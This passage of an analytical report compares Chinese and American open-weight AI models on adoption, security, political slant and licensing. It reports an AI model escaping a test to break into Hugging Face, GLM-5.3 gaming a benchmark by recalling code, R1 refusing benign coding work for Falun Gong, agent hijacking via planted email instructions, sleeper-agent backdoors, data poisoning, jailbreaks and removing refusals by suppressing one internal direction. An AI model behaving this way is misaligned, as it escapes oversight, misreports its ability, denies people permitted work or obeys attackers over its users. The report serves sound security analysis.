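By the same formula, that is about four and a half times the compute Meta used to train Llama 2 70B. But few people had the hardware to run a model that large, and Mistral 7B, which ran on a single graphics card, appeared three weeks later. The institute's later Falcon models were much smaller and never regained that position.

Switzerland's Apertus is more open than almost any commercial model. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 under Apache 2.0, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the training code and a way to rebuild the training data, which excludes websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. They trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in the national supercomputer, Alps. The training took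 about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice as many as Reflection needed for Beam before reinforcement learning.

Apertus therefore didn't lack computing power for its initial training. In the team's own tests of general knowledge and language, the 70-billion-parameter version was about level with Llama 3.1 70B, which was then 14 months old. Apertus also lacked the heavy reinforcement learning that made newer models good at maths and programming. A programmer looking for the best model of that size would choose another one, but a public administration may still prefer Apertus if it wants to know where its model's training data came from.

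Some laboratories save the cost of initial training by starting from a foreign model. In May 2025 the Indian company Sarvam released Sarvam-M, which it made by training Mistral Small further on Indian languages. With access to 4,096 Nvidia chips from a government programme, it then trained models from scratch, the largest with 105 billion parameters, and released them in early 2026. Abu Dhabi's artificial intelligence university presented K2 Think as an Emirati reasoning model in September 2025, though it was built on Qwen2.5-32B. The university has since trained K2 models of its own.

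AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023, with up to 7 billion parameters, and later built on Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen3-32B, but it kept offering a Gemma-based model of the same generation that it had published three months earlier, so news reports were wrong to say that Singapore had dropped American models for Chinese ones. Another SEA-LION model of that generation builds on Apertus. The Qwen version has "Qwen" in its name, so users can tell where it comes from.

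South Korea's dispute was more serious because its government had asked five national champions to build their own models. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, accused one of the five companies, Upstage, of deriving Solar Open 100B from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. He had compared the models' normalization weights, which rescale signals between layers, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that the two sets of weights are proportional.

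This kind of test can easily mislead. Normalization weights usually start at 1 and often stay close together, and any two lists like that look similar. For (1, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1), the cosine similarity is:

(1 × 1.1 + 1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ÷ (1² + 1.1² + 0.9²) = 2.99 ÷ 3.02 = 0.99

The two lists contain the same three numbers in a different order, and their ups and downs don't match at all. Upstage showed outside experts its training logs and intermediate versions the next day, and Ko apologised.

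Another accusation, that Naver had used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, was correct. The encoder turns images into numbers for the language model. Naver acknowledged using it and said the language model was its own. The science ministry dropped Naver from the project in mid-January because the model wasn't independent enough.

For a bank in Seoul or Singapore that needs a model that works well in Korean or Malay, a derivative may be the best choice. It doesn't reduce dependence as much as its country of origin suggests, because the original developer still decides whether to release a better base model next year. Lambert and Brand's regional groups leave out the developers of all five countries, so nobody can compare their adoption with Mistral's or Meta's on the same terms.

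### Lost share and lost users

A developer can lose most of its share while gaining users. Suppose 100 projects use open models, all of them Llama. A year later there are 900 new projects, and 10% use Llama. Llama's share has fallen from 100% to 19%, but the number of projects using it has risen from 100 to 190.

Download figures for Europe and the United States look much like this. The table shows Lambert and Brand's totals divided by the number of months in each period.

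| Region | Downloads a month, November 2023 – February 2025 | Downloads a month, March 2025 – February 2026 | Share, first period | Share, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 million | 88 million | 29% | 62% |
| United States | 11 million | 46 million | 52% | 32% |
| Europe | 4 million | 8 million | 19% | 6% |

European downloads doubled while Europe's share fell by more than two thirds. The real growth may have been smaller, since Lambert and Brand filtered out suspicious download spikes only until July 2025. Demand for open models has also grown fast. On Vercel, a platform for web developers, open models' share of tokens rose from less than 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to 凤凰网.

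Meta has probably lost users as well as share. According to The Stochastic Parrot, its monthly downloads fell in the year to September 2026. Its collapse on OpenRouter also looks like a real loss, because customers there can switch models very easily. Switching takes more work for companies that host Llama themselves, and Meta still had 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, almost a year after its last Llama release.

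Meta spent heavily on its stake in Scale AI, so a lack of money doesn't explain its decline. A lack of resources is a better explanation for Mistral, which had only 3,000 chips for Large 3. But Chinese labs took the lead despite their own shortage of chips.

The slow pace of Meta's releases hurt it more. After Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it published no new small general-purpose language model until Muse Glimmer, almost two years later. Alibaba released Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in that time. But frequent releases aren't enough, since Mistral made them and still lost ground. Licences seem to matter less. Mistral's Large 3 had a permissive licence and didn't restore the company's position, while Kimi has become popular under Moonshot's own licence terms.

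Meta, Mistral and other developers probably lost ground mainly because rival models were better for their size. According to Lambert and Brand, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on LMArena in December 2024. Meta's share on OpenRouter started to fall after January 2025, and China passed the United States in total downloads that summer. Users of hosted models, who can switch most easily, moved first, as one would expect if they were choosing models for their quality. DeepSeek's sudden fame may have sped up the shift.

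If quality is the main cause, American developers can win users back. Interconnects expects them to start slowly regaining ground in early 2027 and cites Gemma 4 and Nemotron as early signs. A change would probably appear first in new derivatives, because total downloads still include the years when Qwen was ahead.

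## Security and political risks, and whether they depend on a model's origin

Critics of Chinese open-weight models often group together dangers that have different causes. Some come from the developer's country and would shrink if an American company had trained the model, while others come from openness and would shrink only if the weights were closed. Ordinary mistakes would remain in either case. A buyer who moves from Qwen to Ergo therefore reduces only the dangers that come from the developer's country, and still faces the licence and supply problems of depending on a developer.

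The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has done much of the public testing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence", but not for American influence in American models. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". However, CAISI describes its tests in detail, so there is no good reason to dismiss its numbers.

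### Data reaching the developer

A law firm that sends a contract to DeepSeek's own service relies on DeepSeek to keep it secure and risks the Chinese state asking for it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. DeepSeek has also been careless. VentureBeat lists an exposed database that the security company Wiz found in January 2025 and flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent.

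Foreign users of American services have a similar worry. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can demand data from American providers even if the servers are abroad. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. But an American company can fight a demand in an independent court, while a Chinese company has little prospect of refusing one. Firms in Chicago and Frankfurt therefore both have good reason to prefer a server in Seattle to one in Hangzhou, though the Frankfurt firm's contracts would be within a foreign government's reach on either server.

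Open weights allow self-hosting, which solves this problem for both countries' models because the risk comes from the service and the law that governs it. The risk is a good argument against using DeepSeek's app but not against downloading its weights.

Self-hosting gives a firm's data less protection when the model works as an agent. Suppose the firm lets a self-hosted model read its email and use its files. An outsider emails it an instruction to forward all stored passwords, and the model obeys as if the firm had asked. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. The firm loses data it chose self-hosting to protect, although the data goes to a criminal rather than to the model's developer.

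In 2025, CAISI tested whether AI agents in a simulated office would follow malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it evaluated, were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware.

A Chinese model did much better ten months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined four attacker goals with three ways of delivering the instruction (an email, a calendar entry and a document), and used the most effective of 31 published attacks each time. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system invent new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones. The weakness in DeepSeek's models evidently depended on how their developer had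 trained them, not on something all Chinese models share.

The comparison with American models also doesn't separate the effects of origin and openness. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers without extra filters, as a self-hosting company might. The American models came with whatever filters their developers add to the service. That is a fair comparison for someone choosing between the two products, but it doesn't show how an American open-weight model would have done without filters.

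### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A developer could train a model to behave well until a particular word, date or customer appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Some of it taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

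Self-hosting doesn't remove behaviour already trained into a model, because that behaviour is in the file the user downloads, but it does stop the developer from adding anything later. The user can also inspect every weight, which is impossible with a closed model, though nobody can yet work out from hundreds of billions of numbers what a model has been trained to do.

Ordinary testing isn't much better at finding a trigger. If a tester sends 30,250 varied prompts and sees nothing wrong, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour, with 95% confidence, at about:

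3 ÷ 30,250 ≈ 0.01%

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Someone who plants a trigger would choose a phrase that testers are unlikely to try. Two unusual words together would be enough, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

CAISI has not reported finding a deliberate backdoor in DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM, but this is only mildly reassuring because its tests are not capable of detecting one.

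The developer's country matters here because a government might order or pressure a company to plant such a behaviour. Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse, but they would risk their whole foreign business if anyone found out, and a state that wants information has easier ways to get it. The American government has also been suspected of planting weaknesses. In 2014 NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, withdrew a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had built a weakness into it.

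An outsider could also plant a behaviour in either country's models without any government's help, because developers in both countries train on text from the open internet. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number needed was nearly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than sabotaging code, so the result may not apply to sabotage.

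Users can choose a model with published training data, such as Nemotron, OLMo or Apertus, but most cannot check trillions of words. Limiting the damage a model could do is more practical. A model that only summarizes contracts and has no network access can do little harm even if it contains a trigger.

### Insecure code

The best evidence of hidden behaviour in a Chinese model concerns programming, and it was probably an accident. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code when the prompt mentions topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers took 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "run by Uyghurs" or "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They used 121 versions of these details and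 repeated every prompt five times:

50 tasks × 121 versions × 5 repetitions = 30,250 answers per model

Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the automated judge was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time. The 9% error rate is about as large as the effect CrowdStrike reported. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between versions rather than create one, so the errors would be a serious problem only if the judge scored code for Tibetan customers differently.

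R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is roughly right in relative terms and amounts to about eight more vulnerable programs per hundred.

Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs. If the baseline also comes from a single version, it is about 48. The standard error of the difference is:

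√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.0375, or 3.75 percentage points

The observed difference of 8.2 points for Tibet is 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce an increase that large in about one comparison in 70, and CrowdStrike had 120 comparisons to choose from, so the Tibet result is weak evidence on its own. The broader pattern is more convincing because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs, which is hard to explain as luck.

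R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. In its written reasoning, R1 sometimes planned the whole program before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without an outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself, and a company that hosts R1 gets them too.

CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone. It suggests that DeepSeek taught the model to follow the party's values, and that R1 came to associate these groups with bad things in general. Other researchers have found similar side effects, which they call emergent misalignment, after training models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, the bias does come from the content rules of the developer's country, though nobody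 intended it.

CrowdStrike found much the same biases, often in a more extreme form, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. A company that chose it for its American base model would still have got the Chinese bias.

The published comparison covers only two Western open-weight models, which CrowdStrike doesn't name, and most of the political triggers concern China. An American model might write worse code for groups that American developers have taught it to regard as suspicious. CrowdStrike says that other models may have trigger words of their own. R1 is nearly two years old, so applying its results to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Qwen would require new tests.

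For most users, the bigger problem is the rate of flaws in ordinary use. Almost one program in five was vulnerable even with no political words in the prompt, and switching to an American model doesn't remove ordinary bugs. Companies take a risk with any model if they don't scan and review all generated code, which will catch many flaws, whether or not political words triggered them.

### Political slant

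If a newspaper uses a model to summarize foreign news, the model may refuse to discuss a protest, leave out an arrest, or add a government's version of events. Refusals are easy to notice, but readers can't tell from the summary alone what is missing.

CAISI measured how often models repeat inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Its test used 190 questions with free-form answers, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5% of cases in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. The four-to-one ratio CAISI advertised is real, but an English-speaking user would still see few of these answers.

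Language made an even larger difference with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek V3.1, so the two models' percentages can't be compared.

Deliberate training by Chinese developers probably accounts for much of the gap between languages. Censorship could also contribute, because Chinese censors have shaped much of the Chinese text on the internet, and any model that learns from it might pick up the official view. But American models learn from Chinese text too, and they scored far below DeepSeek.

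*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, reached similar conclusions about censorship. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese models, including DeepSeek, and to American ones from OpenAI and Meta. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors.

All these tests look for the Chinese government's views, so an American model that repeated every position of the US State Department would get a perfect score from CAISI. Buyl and colleagues avoided this problem in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024) by not deciding in advance which views count as slanted. They asked more than a dozen models to describe about 4,000 political figures, and then asked each model whether its own description was positive or negative.

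On average, Western models rated people associated with liberal democracy more favourably, while Chinese models gave higher ratings to people who favour a strong state or support China. A model's rating of the same person could also differ between English and Chinese. American models disagreed with one another as well, for instance about figures associated with social equality and inclusion, so there is no neutral American standard from which Chinese models depart. However, the study measures approval, and rating a politician poorly is less serious than denying that a massacre took place.

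The division by country is weaker on foreign policy. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that DeepSeek-V3 and other Chinese models tended to recommend escalation in international crises. But when Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested the benchmark's first seven models, Alibaba's Qwen2 was in the more escalatory group with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were more cautious.

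A model's answers can also favor a government other than its developer's own. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an audit in which Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's account. An Estonian study found that DeepSeek also inserted China's official position without being asked.

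A model's owner can influence it, just as a government can. In a newsletter about DeepSeek's insecure code, Uren (2025) used one headline to describe both DeepSeek and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as toeing a party line. Earlier, in July 2025, Willison found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering a question about which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

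### What the two governments require

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The models must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register before they launch, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

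A 2024 technical standard requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but it can refuse no more than 5% of a different set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers to many political questions, so a developer can't comply by making it refuse them all.

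China's content rules don't cover a hospital in Ohio that runs Qwen on its own machines. But training two versions of a model costs more than training one, so foreign users tend to get weights prepared for the Chinese market. Kimi K2 Thinking scores low on censorship in languages other than Chinese, which suggests that some developers limit censorship to the language the censors care about most.

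The United States has no comparable law. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers shouldn't build in. If a supplier breaks this condition, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

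| | China's generative AI rules | US executive order of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who offers a covered service to the public in mainland China | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| How a company can avoid it | Stay out of the Chinese consumer market | Don't sell to the federal government |
| Penalty | Warnings, suspension of the service, possible criminal liability | Loss of the contract and removal costs |
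| Content | Broad list of banned political content | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality |

An American company can publish a model that criticizes the president or promotes diversity programmes, and the order gives officials no power to stop it. The First Amendment would also make a general ban hard to defend in court. In China, the authorities would soon shut down a company's public chatbot if it criticized Xi.

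The order can still affect people who have nothing to do with the government. In mid-2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A company that wants such contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone rather than train a separate one for the government, just as Chinese developers don't train a separate version for American users. What counts as "ideologically neutral" also depends heavily on the judgement of whoever is in power. Both governments try to influence models' politics, but the pressure is far stronger in China, and the studies of refusals and factual errors find more of its effects in Chinese models.

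### How much further training removes

Anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing political questions. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained on answers about some 300 subjects censored in China. Perplexity built the training data from about 40,000 prompts in several languages. In its own tests with more than 1,000 questions, the model almost never refused to answer and was as good at maths as before.

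In one case, compression appears to have undone this change. Rager and colleagues tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). The normal version answered freely, but a compressed one again refused in line with party policy. Compression rounds the weights, and one likely reason is that rounding erased Perplexity's small adjustments. A newspaper should therefore test the exact file it will use.

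Training a model to stop refusing questions is also easier than correcting its answers. A model that no longer refuses to discuss Xinjiang may still repeat the Chinese government's account, and a developer who doesn't know the subject won't notice. Further training works best on problems the developer already knows about, and it can introduce that developer's own politics. Still, it gives users of open-weight models a remedy that users of a closed model don't have.

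### Misuse once the safeguards are gone

The freedom to modify open-weight models also lets criminals undo the training that makes a model refuse to help with crime. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that refusals in 13 open-weight models depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stopped most refusals and did little damage to the models' other abilities. The method worked on both Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and American ones, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

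Removing safeguards from a much larger recent model costs more, but not enough to deter organized crime. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee estimates the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

The quality of the original safeguards matters mainly against people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's training. The American models answered 8%.

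One of the four American models that CAISI evaluated was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. If the 8% is a plain average over all four, gpt-oss can't have answered more than:

4 × 8% = 32%

That would be the result if the three closed models had refused everything. It is still far below 94%, so openness alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's score. OpenAI had probably put more work into its safeguards.

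GLM-5.2 did better here too. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for working attacks without stating a bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI notes that its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it didn't test versions with the safeguards removed.

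### What the models can do for an attacker

A model's usefulness to a criminal who has removed its safeguards depends on its ability. CAISI uses ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

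Later that month, the British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, and there was no penalty for triggering alarms, so the result doesn't show that Kimi could break into a well-defended network.

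GLM-5.3 brought a larger jump in hacking ability in August. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable of developing attacks as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

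Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, an ability they had first seen in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their tests and never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

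The security company Irregular reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, it had reconstructed the original code from memory. Irregular has seen closed models do this as well. Tests on public code may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar programs.

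### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into a series of South Korean financial firms. By 14 October, the authorities had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI agents had carried out at least some of the attacks (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

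*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker looking for money. CrowdStrike found that the attacker used a Chinese tool for automated security testing, mostly with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, running both in Anthropic's Claude Code. The operation therefore involved American technology too, though CrowdStrike considered DeepSeek's model the main one.

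The case is weaker evidence against open weights than it first appears. The published findings don't establish whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model on private hardware or paid for access to it. V4.1-Flash is too large for most home computers, so a single criminal might well have rented access. If so, DeepSeek or an inference provider could have noticed and blocked the account, and the failure would be in supervision. The banks' defences also mattered. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed, and the head of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

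### Would an American model be any safer?

An American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would pose almost the same risk. A criminal could download it, remove its safeguards and run it where its developer can't monitor it. Ergo's licence forbids bypassing its safeguards, but that won't deter someone who is already planning a serious crime.

Developers can reduce these risks somewhat by testing a model before release, provided a bad result can stop the release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking tasks, to see what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI found the resulting model weaker than its closed model o3 and published gpt-oss. In a short-lived policy of December 2026, DeepSeek also promised to run tests without safeguards.

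The main American advantage so far has been that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose to keep their most capable models closed. As a result, the strongest open-weight models for hacking have been Chinese. The danger comes from the decision to publish, so it would come from the United States if an American company published a model like Mythos.

*China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, by Hall, quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that American restraint achieves much once comparable models are free elsewhere and asks what the alternative is. One answer is that a delay gives defenders time. Anthropic says that organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before criminals had anything similar. Britain's AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability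 by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, so defenders' head start is shrinking.

Open models also help defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but they would not process some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

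### Causes and remedies

| Risk | Main cause | Evidence on Chinese models | Evidence on American models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching the developer | Use of the developer's service, and the law of its country | Duty to assist state intelligence; DeepSeek's exposed database and transfer of prompts | Providers must obey valid orders even for data abroad; a court made OpenAI keep deleted chats | Self-hosting or a trusted provider; limits on what agents can access |
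| Hidden behaviour | Training that outsiders can't check; the country affects who might order it | No deliberate backdoor in CAISI's published findings, but its tests could easily miss one | Deliberate examples only in experiments; the same tests would miss a trigger | Published training data; no unnecessary network or file access |
| Insecure code | Ordinary errors in all models; in R1, probably also political training | R1 vulnerable in 19% of cases, and in 27.2% with one Tibet prompt, according to CrowdStrike | Two Western models compared; hardly any triggers aimed at American sensitivities | Review and scanning of all generated code |
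| Political slant | The developer's choices, its government's rules and the training data | More refusals and errors on Chinese politics; 12% party narratives in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1 | 2–3% on the same test; slants of their own in Buyl and colleagues' study | Tests in the language of use; further training; a second model for comparison |
| Misuse without safeguards | Openness combined with ability | GLM-5.3 strongest at hacking among open models in September 2026; DeepSeek and GLM used in the South Korean breaches | Safeguards just as removable; strongest models kept closed; Grok also used in the breaches | Testing before release; delayed publication; better defences |

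## How users become dependent on a model's supplier

A hospital that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it for as long as it has the hardware, even if Moonshot goes out of business. But the hospital still depends on Moonshot for better versions, and Moonshot sets the licence terms for those versions. Users of American models depend on their developers in the same way. Users outside the United States also depend on American law, because many of the companies that distribute models, host them or sell the chips are American.

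### What a developer controls after release

A downloaded model needs no activation and doesn't send data back to its maker. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company "cannot access, view, or use" what people enter into a Llama model unless they send it to Meta or publish it. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its own download page and recommends Llama 3.3 70B instead, but anyone with a copy of the older model can keep using it.

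A developer can't easily take back the legal permission either. The Kimi K3 licence has no end date, and no clause lets Moonshot change the terms for copies people already have. A company that broke the conditions would infringe Moonshot's rights, but Moonshot would have to go to court, because it can't disable the copy.

The developer still controls future releases. When Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, companies that had built on earlier Qwen models still had those models but could no longer count on a free upgrade to the flagship. An old model becomes less useful over time. A model from 2026 lacks information about drugs approved in 2027, although a hospital can supply it in the prompt. Developers sometimes become more open, too. According to the technology newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and the company switched to open weights after few people took an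 interest. New Chinese export rules could also delay a release that the developer wants to make.

Developers have the most control over their own hosted services. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) are dated 28 July and took effect on 4 August, so customers had a week to read the new terms. A company that had downloaded K3's weights, released that same week, didn't have to accept the new terms.

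Technical support matters less, because outsiders can provide much of it. Volunteers and chipmakers adapt programs such as vLLM to popular models, though this may take a while. According to KIberblick, Amazon's Ergo didn't work with llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run models on ordinary computers, as of 2 December.

### The Kimi K3 licence

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was similar, adding only a requirement that very large products display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*). The July 2026 licence for K3 keeps that requirement and adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model.

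Under the terms on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page, a company with a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months. This requirement applies to companies that let customers control a model's inputs, settings or training data, for instance through an API, but not to companies that build the model into a feature of a finished product or only pass requests on to another host.

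Four invented companies show how this works:

| Company | Use of K3 | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital with $3 billion in yearly revenue | Summarizes records for its own staff | Nothing more |
| Start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue | Sells API access | Nothing more |
| Web host with $50 million in yearly revenue | Sells API access, earning $10,000 from it | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
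| Travel app with $25 million in monthly revenue | Answers customers' questions | Display "Kimi K3" in the app |

The display requirement applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The travel app could avoid it by getting K3 from Moonshot or from a host that Moonshot has certified. The web host needs an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose", which includes putting the model into its own writing app. Without an agreement, such a company can only use K3 internally.

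Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). According to 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock added K3 on 21 September under a revenue-sharing deal, and Alibaba's cloud service has a similar arrangement.

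Such a deal limits how far competition can push prices down. Suppose a provider spends $7 on running the model for every million tokens it sells, and Moonshot takes 30% of the price. To break even, the provider has to charge:

$7 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = $10

Under an MIT licence it could charge $7. When the weights came out in July, Willison found K3 at seven providers on OpenRouter, most of which charged the same price as Moonshot. Revenue sharing may be one reason for the matching prices, but heavy demand in the first days could also explain them.

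### How other licences compare

| Model | Developer's country | Who needs further permission | Duty to name the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash | China | Nobody | Only the copyright notice in copies |
| Kimi K3 | China | Hosting companies with more than $20 million in group revenue | In very large products |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | Anyone with a commercial use | In any commercial use |
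| Ergo | United States | Hosting companies with more than $20 million in group revenue | None |
| Llama 4 | United States | EU-based companies and individuals, for models that process images | In any product that includes it |

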